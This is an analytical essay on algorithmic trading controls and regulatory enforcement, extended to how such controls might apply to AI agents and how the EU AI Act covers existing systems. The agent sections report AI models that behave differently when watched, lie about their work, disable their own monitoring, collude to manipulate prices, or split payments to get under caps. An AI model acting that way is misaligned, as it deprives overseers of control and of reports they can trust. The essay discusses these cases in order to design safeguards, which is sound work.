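All the firms in the 2018 review had pre-trade controls as well, but many were basic. Some firms capped the number of messages for the whole day, while better ones set a cap for each 15 minutes. Under a daily cap, a faulty program could send a full day's messages within minutes. The London trading day has 34 quarter-hours, so splitting the cap evenly between them would stop the program after about 3% of the daily total. Better firms also adjusted their size limits to each share's normal trading volume, instead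 of using one fixed figure for a whole strategy.

The FCA also found limits set far above normal trading activity, and warned that firms would set limits too high if changing them was too much trouble. Citigroup's limits had the same problem four years later.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trade controls | Present at every firm, often basic | Adequate at every firm, sometimes with no clear owner |
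| Definition of a material change | Firms struggled to give one | Clear at most firms |
| Inventory of algorithms | Some firms had only generic descriptions | Complete at most firms |
| Records of testing and approval | Often poor | Poor at some firms |
| Compliance staff's knowledge | Uneven | Still uneven |
| Market abuse | Developers needed more training | Some firms considered it mainly after trading, not during testing |

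Most of these areas improved, and the FCA judged that self-assessments were better than in 2018. But the two reviews covered different kinds of firm. The first included investment banks and investment managers, and found that senior managers at firms that did not specialise in algorithms sometimes knew too little about them. The second covered only specialists, which would probably have looked better even if nothing had changed. The first review also relied on work done before MiFID II applied, when many of the shortcomings did not yet break its rules.

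The table is therefore weak evidence about banks. The FCA's warning to wholesale banks in November 2026 suggests the improvement among specialists may not have spread far.

Seven and a half years passed between the two reviews. A firm that traded throughout would have written about seven annual self-assessments, and the 2025 review started from the latest one. The FCA also supervises firms individually and wrote to principal trading firms in 2023, but a firm could still reasonably have expected that nobody outside it would read several of its self-assessments.

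### Old algorithms in new markets

The 2025 review found that many firms took algorithms they had used for years in one market and introduced them in another. These firms put the algorithms through the same review and approval as newly written ones, which the FCA listed as good practice.

These trading firms did not relax their checks on an algorithm because it was familiar. In this respect they were stricter than the FDA's 510(k) process for medical devices. This makes sense, because an order size that is harmless in a heavily traded share can move the price of a thinly traded one by several percent.

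An algorithm gets a full examination when it enters a different market, but only the yearly validation if it stays in the same one, even if that market has changed just as much. Retesting algorithms whenever trading volumes cross a set threshold would help close this gap.

The FCA also found that some firms' policies were out of date, including those on testing and deploying algorithms. This could well be a sign of fading attention, since a policy goes out of date when nobody compares it with what the firm does. But the technology could also have changed quickly while staff paid as much attention as ever. The FCA did not say how many firms had the problem or how old their policies were.

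Pre-trade controls, which protect a firm's own money, were adequate at all ten firms. If familiarity were making firms careless, these controls should have deteriorated along with the firms' policies. The pattern therefore fits the cost explanation better than the novelty explanation.

### Penalties for weak controls

The SEC has penalised firms under the Market Access Rule since its 2013 case against Knight Capital. Law360 (2021) put total penalties at about $80 million for the rule's first ten years. Knight lost more than five times that amount in one morning, so fines were probably not a large firm's main reason to avoid a runaway program. Fines matter more for faults that mainly hurt people outside the firm.

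Some of the better-known penalties are:

| Year | Firm | Authority | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Knight Capital | SEC | $12 million |
| 2015 | Goldman Sachs | SEC | $7 million |
| 2016 | Merrill Lynch | SEC | $12.5 million |
| 2017 | Deutsche Bank, Citigroup, J.P. Morgan and Interactive Brokers | FINRA and exchanges | $4.75 million in total |
| 2018 | Instinet | FINRA and exchanges | More than $1.5 million |
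| 2024 | Citigroup's London trading firm | FCA and PRA | £61.6 million in total |

Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 million of the 2017 total, more than the other three firms combined, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). ThinkAdvisor (2018) reported that Instinet's case involved FINRA and several exchanges.

In the Merrill Lynch case, the SEC found that the firm had set a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. An order could be about 63 times the usual daily volume and still pass.

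The same kind of failing was still common a decade later. When FINRA's staff check compliance with the Market Access Rule, they find firms whose limits are missing or unreasonable for their business (FINRA, 2025). Some firms raise a client's limit during the day without approval and never lower it. Others exempt certain types of order from their price checks, or let an exchange set their limits, although the rule gives the broker direct and exclusive control. Some count messages separately on each connection, so a client can exceed a sensible total by using several connections.

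Firms can also run a control and ignore its results. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA and NYSE American Charges for Market Access Failures* describes a firm that received 3,800 alerts about possible spoofing before the market opened and closed about 98% of them without proper review. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The firm's alert for traders pushing a price up or down required a client to make at least 30 trades in one security within 60 seconds, so it would miss slower attempts.

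Law360's article criticised regulators for teaching firms the rule through penalties. The SEC had issued little formal guidance, so brokers had to work out the standard from settlements, mostly with FINRA and the exchanges. If that is right, cases would naturally decline somewhat as the standard became clearer, but that would not explain why FINRA was still finding such basic mistakes in 2025.

### How long a case takes

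The SEC penalised Knight 14 months after its failure and Goldman Sachs 22 months after the bank sent thousands of mispriced options orders in August 2013. The UK authorities took about two years to fine Citigroup. These accidents were obvious and their dates were known. Cases that begin with a routine inspection can take much longer.

The stock exchange IEX lists 29 settlements in its *Disciplinary Actions*, dated from April 2018 to February 2026. Each case number seems to begin with the year the investigation opened. For example, the number for Instinet's case, which settled in 2018, starts with 2013. If so, the median time from opening to settlement is about four years, and the longest is more than seven.

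The number of settlements on the list rose from three in 2018 to six in 2025, with none in 2019. None of the settlements since the start of 2025 came from an investigation opened after 2023. The 2025 settlements mostly reflect how hard investigators were looking around 2020, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that attention is growing.

None of these figures is a full count of Market Access Rule cases. Law360's total stops in 2021. IEX's list omits penalties and does not name the rules that firms broke, so some entries may not involve pre-trade controls. Adding other exchanges' lists would count some cases several times, because FINRA and the exchanges often settle together, as they did with Instinet.

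European cases are even harder to count because national supervisors publish their own decisions and may cite a national rule instead of RTS 6. The Citigroup fines are prominent European penalties for weak trading controls, but they don't show how often supervisors punish smaller failings.

### Fewer examiners in the United States

The SEC lost about 18% of its employees in the year to September 2025, according to *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's auditor of the federal government. The GAO found that the Division of Examinations, which inspects firms, lost 14% of its staff, Enforcement lost 18%, and Trading and Markets lost 22%. Most of those who left the agency took a financial incentive to leave.

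The GAO also interviewed 61 employees, 33 of whom said departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or expertise with them. The sample was not representative, but the concern is plausible for algorithmic trading, where an examiner needs to know both the rules and the software.

Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) takes further figures from the SEC's budget request:

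| Financial year | Examinations staff (full-time equivalent) | Share of brokers examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1,066 | 53% |
| 2026 | 942 | 45% (estimate) |
| 2027 | 952 (requested) | 45% (estimate) |

The GAO counts about 3,200 brokers, so the fall from 53% to 45% means that roughly 250 fewer are examined each year. The percentages include examinations by FINRA and other industry bodies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline comes from the SEC. FINRA's members fund it, so the federal cuts did not directly reduce its staff. FINRA and the exchanges also bring most Market Access Rule cases, so the SEC's losses matter less for this rule than the first column suggests.

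An examination may also skip trading controls. Examiners might spend weeks on how a broker sells annuities to retired people and never ask about its order limits. They therefore probably checked the limits of well below 45% of brokers.

Each year the SEC publishes a list of subjects its examiners will concentrate on. In the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), the part on brokers' trading practices covers topics including extended trading hours, municipal bonds and how brokers route orders, but does not mention the Market Access Rule. Trading algorithms appear under "emerging financial technologies", together with AI and automated investment tools, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Highlights 2026 Exam Priorities*. "Emerging" is an odd label for trading algorithms, which have been common for two decades. They may be getting some attention because they are now grouped with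 newer technologies.

The SEC gives priority to investment advisers it has never examined, particularly recently registered ones. Tying review to novelty in this way is sensible because examiners know least about these firms. But when the number of examinations falls, long-established firms may wait longer for their next one.

The SEC's exam priorities for 2027 again include brokers' trading practices and emerging technologies (SEC, 2026). Hunter (2026) reports in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that examiners previously concentrated on what firms said about their use of AI, but will now look more at whether firms can defend themselves against threats such as faked voices and videos. Examiners can still check order limits because the lists are not exhaustive, but firms have little reason to expect questions about a rule from 2010 when the list changes with the latest threat.

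The SEC also brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 as leaders changed and staff left, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and FINRA Enforcement Trends for Broker-Dealers* (2026). Both the SEC and FINRA returned to focusing on fraud against ordinary investors. The SEC spent $694 million on enforcement in 2025 and expected to spend $607 million in 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) reported.

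The SEC's leaders present some of this as a choice. They believe earlier cases misapplied the law and wasted resources on conduct that did little harm, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC’s Latest Enforcement Results and Budget Request Affirm Focus on Fraud*. Newsfile's *SEC Division of Examinations Announces 2026 Priorities* (2025) quotes Atkins as saying that examinations "should not be a 'gotcha' exercise". A firm that sets a limit too high without causing an accident is an obvious candidate for gentler treatment under this policy.

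The cuts affected the whole agency and came from a government-wide drive to reduce staff, so politics and cost explain them better than officials having grown used to trading algorithms. The Market Access Rule has persisted so far. FINRA was still checking whether brokers complied with it, and reporting failures, in December 2025. The rule could fairly be called weakened if the share of brokers examined kept falling and FINRA did not make up the difference.

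### Why a low number of cases is ambiguous

Few penalties could mean that firms obey the rule or that nobody is looking. The number of cases depends on both:

cases = firms × share breaking the rule × share of those caught × share of those penalised

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 firms must follow a rule and 10% break it. Examiners catch half the offenders and penalise 40% of those they catch, which makes 20 cases. Some years later, 20% of firms break the rule, but examiners catch only a quarter of them. If they still penalise 40% of those they catch, there are again 20 cases, although twice as many firms are breaking the rule.

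The number of cases also depends on enforcement policy. If the regulator decided to penalise only 10% of the offenders it caught, cases would fall from 20 to 5 with no change in firms' behaviour or in the number of examinations.

The number of problems per examination is more informative, but it can mislead too. An agency with fewer staff usually skips the firms it considers safest, so it finds more problems per examination. Better tools also raise this number. The SEC plans to use AI in its examinations, and lawyers quoted by Hunter expect that examiners "may simply find more" even though their priorities are the same. A rise in findings in 2027 might therefore reflect better software rather than worse behaviour.

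A small random sample would largely solve the selection problem. If examiners chose 100 brokers with market access by lot each year and tested the same controls at each, a large change in the failure rate would be unlikely to come from the choice of firms. Tax authorities use random audits for this reason. But examiners would spend time on firms that are probably fine, which is harder to justify after 14% of their colleagues have left.

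Regulators could also measure accidents without visiting anyone. An analyst could use CAT to count how often a program bought more shares than its parent order called for, and exchanges know how many trades they cancel because of erroneous prices. If penalties fell while such errors became rarer relative to the number of orders, the more likely explanation would be better compliance. If the errors became more common instead, regulators could reasonably suspect that supervisors were missing more.

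Accident counts would miss limits that are far too high but that no order has yet reached. To find such limits, supervisors would have to collect brokers' limits and compare them with normal trading. For each stock it trades, a broker could report its maximum order size divided by the stock's average daily volume. The figure for the stock in the Merrill Lynch case would have been 63, which an examiner could have spotted on a spreadsheet without waiting for an accident.

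## Which trading controls work for AI agents

An examiner can compare a broker's order limit with a stock's daily volume because both are numbers of shares. Such comparisons are harder for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software tools with little human approval of each step, because no single unit measures all of an agent's actions. For example, an agent asked to find a small company a cheaper supplier of boxes might read some websites, email three suppliers, accept one supplier's terms through an online form, pay a deposit and update the company's inventory records.

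Trading has four features that make it easier to control. Every order is a standard message, with the price and quantity in fixed fields, so a simple program can check it. Orders pass through a gateway, where the firm or its broker can stop them. Each order has a measurable size, and the firm can usually cancel an order that has not yet traded.

The deposit has most of these features, because a payment is also a standard message that states an amount and goes through a bank. The emails have almost none. A filter can count emails but cannot easily tell whether one discloses a customer list. Accepting the supplier's terms may commit the company to three years of purchases, even though the form contains no amount to check against a limit.

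The main trading controls all have equivalents for agents, but usually with something missing:

| Trading control | Equivalent for agents | What is missing | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size limit | Spending cap | Many actions have no measurable size | Limits for each type of action and each task |
| Order throttle | Limit on the use of software tools | Agents can act through several gateways | One gateway with a shared allowance |
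| Testing | Trial in a copy of the firm's systems | Inputs are not standard, and behaviour may differ in tests | Slow release and checks on live work |
| Kill switch | Withdrawal of the agent's access | Most actions take effect at once | Delays on risky actions, and a backup system |
| Market-wide halt | Halt for every agent that uses one model | No shared gateway or price outside markets | Triggers based on flows of money |
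| Order record | Log of actions | No standard message or identifier | Agent identifiers, and records kept by the recipient |

### How much agents trade today

Programs already do most of the trading in the large share and futures markets, but very few of them are AI agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told MPs in July that agentic trading was still "more talk than actuality" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

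The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank conducted with the FCA. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the share of firms that use agents with each level of freedom:

| What the agents can do | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
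| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can use several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so the 2% is about two firms. Fewer than one firm in ten expected its agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide what to trade.

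In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view agrees with the survey.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Most of the gap probably comes from the word "autonomy", which can describe an agent that files documents without asking for approval as well as one that trades shares.

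Officials are therefore studying agentic trading before much of it exists. When an MP asked Bailey whether the Bank still had strong teams working on climate change, he replied that it had to allocate its resources by relative risk, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly". He was thinking largely of cyber attacks, which Breeden also considers a more immediate danger than agentic trading. Novelty would explain this early attention, but so would risk if officials expect the danger to grow. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart once agents no longer seem new.

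### Limits on a single agent

A per-payment spending cap works much like a maximum order value and has the same weakness. An agent capped at £1,000 per payment can still make a £5,000 purchase in five payments. Citigroup's staff split an order in 2018 to get around an exchange's limit, and an agent told to complete a purchase might do the same. Capping total spending for the whole task would prevent this, just as a running total of child orders stops a program from buying more than the parent order called for.

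A firm can set a separate limit for each type of action that has no price. It might let an agent read 10,000 customer records and change 50 a day, but not export records or sign contracts. These limits are crude, because one record can matter more than the other 9,999, but they are easy to enforce. They resemble the part of the Market Access Rule that blocks a client from trading a particular share.

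A firm could also require a person to approve anything unusual. This works for a few actions a day. If an agent asks for approval hundreds of times, the person will start clicking through the requests, as Citigroup traders did with pop-up warnings. Breeden thinks relying on a human to check every action is unlikely to be realistic.

### Ten thousand agents under one cap

Limits on individual agents do little to restrict what many agents do together. Suppose 10,000 savers each use an agent to move their money to wherever it seems safest and earns the most. All the agents run on the same AI model, and each can move at most £1,000 a minute. Together they can still move £10 million a minute. If each saver has £20,000, the agents can move all £200 million in 20 minutes.

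The danger depends on how similarly the agents respond to events. Say that each agent moves money in one minute out of every 100, on average, and moves the full £1,000 when it does:

| | Agents act independently | Agents all respond to the same signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average flow | £100,000 a minute | £100,000 a minute |
| Typical minute | About £100,000 | Nothing |
| Busiest minute of the day | About £130,000 | £10 million |

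A bank that looked only at the average flow would see no difference between the two columns. Lowering the cap to £100 a minute would extend the 20 minutes to more than three hours, but the agents could no longer pay an ordinary £500 bill in one payment.

Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, has a similar worry. The committee believes that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended, as the sell program did on 6 May 2010.

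A cap on the whole group would address the problem more directly, but whoever enforces it must be able to see the whole group's trades. If the savers use 20 banks and their agents all start buying the same share, each bank sees about 500 agents moving at most £500,000 a minute. The company that supplies the model receives requests from all 10,000 agents but may not know which requests lead to payments. The payment system's operator handles all the money but cannot tell an agent's payment from a person's. A group cap would therefore need a marker on each payment showing which model the agent used.

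If all the money is leaving one bank, that bank can see the total and could cap it. Limiting withdrawals to £2 million a minute would slow the agents down, but every customer would then know that the bank was worried about its cash.

The survey found that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, according to 凤凰网. Three suppliers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power, so a faulty update or an outage at one of them could affect many firms at once. The firms' agents wouldn't necessarily act alike, because two firms can rent computers from the same supplier and run different models on them.

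### Throttles

A throttle is the easiest trading control to reuse. A token bucket can limit an agent's calls to a payment tool just as it limits a program's orders, without analyzing what the agent is doing.

A rate limit on an AI agent needs a gateway that all the agent's actions pass through. A trading program reaches an exchange only through a member's connection, but an agent may have a web browser, an email account and a command line, and may be able to start other agents. Suppose a firm gives an agent 12 tools and limits each to 10 actions a minute, allowing 120 actions a minute. If the agent starts five copies of itself, and each copy gets its own allowance, the total rises to 720. FINRA has criticised brokers for similarly counting a client's messages separately on each connection.

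A firm can avoid this by routing all the agent's actions through one piece of software and making every copy share one allowance. This gives the firm a single place to enforce limits and keep logs, but if the software fails, all the work stops. An agent's actions in a web browser remain difficult to control, because a click may do nothing or may order 500 boxes.

Throttles also protect less well against AI agents than against trading systems, because an agent can do serious harm in a single action. A throttle would have caught Knight Capital's faulty router early, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a company's only copy of its accounts.

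The throttle on repeated execution in RTS 6 may be a better model than a simple speed limit, because it stops the program altogether. An agent may try other approaches when one fails. A firm could stop it after, say, 20 failed attempts at the same task. This would catch an agent that keeps looking for a way past a block, even if its attempts are too slow to trigger a speed limit.

### Testing an agent

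Conformance tests carry over well, since a firm can easily check that an agent fills in a payment form correctly. Simulation is harder. A trading program takes in mostly prices and quantities, and a firm can test it by replaying years of them. But an agent may have to deal with any email or web page, including text written to trick it into sending money, and past data can't cover everything that someone might write.

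An agent that passes its tests may still make many serious errors in use. If it completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious error, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.3%. At 1 million tasks a day, that rate would allow up to 3,000 serious errors a day.

Even this calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in live use. Breeden cited evidence that some models do not. The Hong Kong outlet now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that models learn to cheat and lie and that they "cover things up", and said the Bank had heard this from their developers.

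Neither of them was describing an accident on a trading desk, so their remarks don't show how often a trading agent would behave differently in a test. But they identify a problem that trading firms hardly had to consider. An ordinary trading program behaves differently in a test only if its inputs differ or someone has written code to make it do so, and a reviewer can look for that code. An AI model can do this without such code, so a reviewer can't rule it out by reading the model's code.

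Car regulators faced a comparable problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road. A firm could similarly pick one in every 1,000 of an agent's live tasks at random and review it closely. If it found far more rule-breaking there than in its tests, it would know the tests were misleading.

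A limited live release also caps losses even if the earlier tests were unreliable, but a small trial cannot show how thousands of agents will affect one another.

Controls are also harder to apply when a firm rents its model. Only 24% of the firms in the Bank's survey said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, ifeng.com reports. A supplier's update can also change the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day. A firm can retest before such a change only if its contract lets it keep the old version until the tests are finished.

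### Switching an agent off

To stop an agent, a firm can end the program and withdraw the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The second step matters more, because another copy of the agent may still be running elsewhere.

This prevents new actions, but an AI agent has far fewer pending actions to cancel than a trading system does. An email has usually arrived by the time anyone notices a mistake, and a UK bank transfer often takes only seconds. Knight could sell its unwanted shares to another firm at a discount, but a firm can't dispose of a leaked customer list that way.

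Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. If an agent has cancelled a company's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy, switching it off leaves the company uninsured. A trading firm has the same problem when a kill switch interrupts a hedge, but its staff know which trade is missing. An agent may have planned the steps itself, so someone has to work out what it was about to do.

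The AI Consortium, which brings together experts from finance, technology companies and universities to advise the Bank and the FCA, has warned that a kill switch could stop payments. This changes the calculation of when to use one. Suppose that a faulty payments agent would cost a bank £4 million while staff investigated, and that a false alarm would cost £2 million because thousands of people would receive their wages late. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the bank should stop the agent when:

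*p* × £4,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × £2,000,000

This is true only if *p* is above one third, compared with about 5% in the earlier trading example. The bank can lower the threshold by keeping a simpler system ready to take over. If that reduced the cost of a false alarm to £200,000, it would make sense to stop the agent at any probability above about 5%. A backup that nobody has used for years may not work, so the bank would have to run some payments through it regularly.

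A delay can also make some actions cancellable again. A bank could send an agent's smaller payments immediately but hold those above £10,000 for an hour, during which the kill switch could cancel them. The delay would be a nuisance for someone buying a car.

A switch is no use if nobody knows it is needed. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Trading firms have also lost their monitoring, but through human error, as when a software change disabled Citigroup's checks in 2021. In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* said that recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both individual agents and groups of them.

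Firms need to keep the kill switch and the monitoring software where the agent has no permission to change them. RTS 6 already requires some separation by giving compliance staff access to the kill switch or to the people who control it. For an agent, the separation also has to be technical, because an agent that maintains a firm's software may have access to its own monitoring programs.

### Halting every agent at once

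Market-wide halts need little adaptation for agents that trade on exchanges. Limit up-limit down works the same way whether a person or an agent sent the orders. It is harder to decide whether to add a halt for agents alone.

Breeden raised the possibility of safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

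A halt for agents alone would resemble South Korea's sidecar, which blocks some computerised orders while other trading continues. If agents had placed many of the waiting buy orders, the halt could worsen a shortage of buyers, much as the withdrawal of automated traders did on 6 May 2010. Suppose 1 million shares are for sale and buyers want 800,000, or 80% of them. If agents account for 300,000 of the shares for sale and 500,000 of the shares wanted, halting them leaves 700,000 for sale and buyers for only 300,000, or about 43%.

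A halt that covers everyone avoids this problem, so the existing rules seem better suited to exchanges. Outside markets there may be no price to trigger a halt. In the savings example, a regulator could use the speed at which money leaves a bank, but it would need that figure every minute. The supplier of a model could stop every agent that uses it, but that might interrupt hospitals and shops as well as savers.

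Halts also don't stop collusion, because colluding traders may keep prices steady. 凤凰网 describes Wharton School research in which simulated AI traders manipulated prices without communicating, by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. Each trader could stay within every limit on price, size and speed, so a supervisor would have to look for the pattern across all the traders.

The Bank of England is studying how AI agents behave in groups through Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The researchers have AI agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and look for design features that cause herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same assets at once. In April, the Bank cited this kind of work when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see"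 approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Simulations could be more useful for agents than for ordinary trading programs, whose owners keep the code secret. Many agents use models that anyone can rent, so researchers can put the real model in their simulated market. Researchers still have to guess what instructions and data each firm gives the model.

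Suppose, as an invented example, Logos found that each cent of decline led to another 0.9 cents of selling pressure when all the agents used one model, and 0.5 cents when they used five. By the earlier formula for feedback, the same sale would lower the price five times as far with one model as with five. That would be a good reason to limit how much trading depends on a single model. If the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model, such a limit would achieve little.

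### Recording which agent did what

A supervisor investigating a sudden rush of payments needs to know who was behind them. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee expects that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. MiFID II already requires something similar in trading, where firms must report a code for the algorithm that made each decision.

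A useful record of an agent's £640 payment would include the owner's name, the model and its version, and what the owner had authorised, as well as the code. If the owner had authorised household bills and the agent spent the £640 on a cryptocurrency, the record would show that it had exceeded its instructions.

At a forum on 28 October 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig imagined a household appliance that earns rewards on Ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts them towards groceries, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). It is unclear whether the developer of such a program should have to register, who is responsible for what it does and how a regulator would find the customer. Selig said the present framework assumes regulators can identify every market participant and the role each one plays.

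The CFTC organised the forum as the first in a series of public discussions. One of its two sessions covered whether and how the agency's rules apply when an agent trades for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agenda included no proposal for a new rule. The named panellists came mostly from companies and industry groups, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

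The CFTC made Selig's problem harder when it withdrew Regulation AT in 2020, which left it without a list of the firms that use ordinary algorithms, let alone agents.

An agent can also write an account of what it did, but Bailey's remarks about models that lie suggest that nobody should rely on it. CAT offers a better method. Both sides report each transfer, so a missing or altered report shows up as a mismatch. For agents, the software that carries out each action could keep one record, and the bank or website that receives the request could keep another.

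A central database of these records would draw even stronger objections than CAT did. Orders reveal what people invest in, while an agent's logs may contain their emails, medical appointments and shopping. It would be more sensible for firms to keep the logs and for regulators to request them after an incident, as they do with trading firms' source code. The logs would then need a common format, or regulators could spend months combining them.

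### Are the existing rules enough?

UK financial regulators mostly write technology-neutral rules, which cover an activity however a firm carries it out. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the FCA would rely on two such sets of rules for agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The senior managers regime makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm, and the consumer duty requires firms to put their customers' interests first. A customer who loses money has the same claim to protection whether an agent or an employee made the mistake.

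The FCA's *The Mills Review* sees no need to rush into writing rules, and calls the FCA's focus on outcomes the right basis for supervising AI. A rule written for today's agents might soon be out of date, as the CFTC argued about Regulation AT. It would also give firms a reason to insist that their products are not agents, just as some trading firms might argue that their software is not algorithmic.

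Members of the AI Consortium have also asked whether the risks of AI trading are new. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in October that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). The question is fair because all three risks are older than AI. Hedge funds with similar models sold together in August 2007, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023 without using AI agents.

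Breeden is less confident that the existing rules will be enough. She pointed out that nobody designed them for autonomous agents, and said more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England expects the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI.

Legal responsibility for AI agents is uncertain. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that a person who appoints a human agent is normally liable for what the agent does within the agreed remit, while the agent is liable for going beyond it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable. Bailey thought the bank would probably be responsible instead, but stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the courts had hardly tested the point. If he is right, banks have a strong reason to be careful with their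 own agents, and existing rules may handle a single bank's mistakes fairly well.

Those rules are less useful for the 10,000 savers. £10 million can still move in a minute even if each of the 20 banks keeps its agents within their caps, treats its customers well and has an executive who can prove it. Fining a bank would make no sense, because none of them did anything wrong. *The Mills Review* also predicts that the risk will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as AI moves from recommending to acting. The international guidance that the Bank has helped to write covers management oversight, testing and incidents, which are mostly matters for each firm too.

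Regulators could set more market-wide limits to control groups of agents and still keep their rules technology-neutral. Limit up-limit down applies to everyone who trades a share, and a rule about how quickly money can leave a bank could apply to both agents and people with phones. Identification rules are the main exception, because a payment system can't slow down the agents that use a faulty model unless their payments carry a label that people's payments don't need.

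## How AI law treats systems already in use

Most law written specifically for AI imposes its heaviest duties when a company releases or changes a system, much like the FDA's 510(k) process and the testing rules for trading programs. Other duties begin on a set date, after an incident, or when a company grows large enough. If a system has run unchanged for years, only these other duties can require anyone to look at it again. By contrast, a limit on how quickly money can leave a bank would cover every payment, however old the software behind it was.

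### What sets off each duty

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, concern high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

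Three US state laws cover frontier models, general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*, better known as SB 315, became law in July 2026. All three put their strictest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

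| Trigger | EU AI Act | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New or changed system | Conformity assessment before sale and after a substantial modification | Public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model |
| Passage of time | Monitoring throughout a high-risk system's life; expiry dates on some certificates | Yearly review of the developer's safety framework; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
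| Incident | Report of a serious incident, normally within 15 days | Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Scale | Extra duties for very large platforms and some widely used models | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |

### A hiring system sold before the cut-off

An imaginary program called Shortlist scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. Its maker sells the first copy to a retailer in June 2027 and never redesigns it.

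Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to move that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the dates were moved because technical standards were late, national authorities were slow to be set up, and these delays would have led to extra costs.

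The new dates also change which systems are exempt. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it also indefinitely exempts every hiring system first sold during the extra 16 months, including Shortlist. Under the old date, Shortlist's maker would have had to comply before selling it.

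Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Shortlist's maker could therefore sell identical copies to a thousand more employers in 2030 without a conformity assessment. This gives a company with an unfinished product a reason to find one customer by 1 December 2027.

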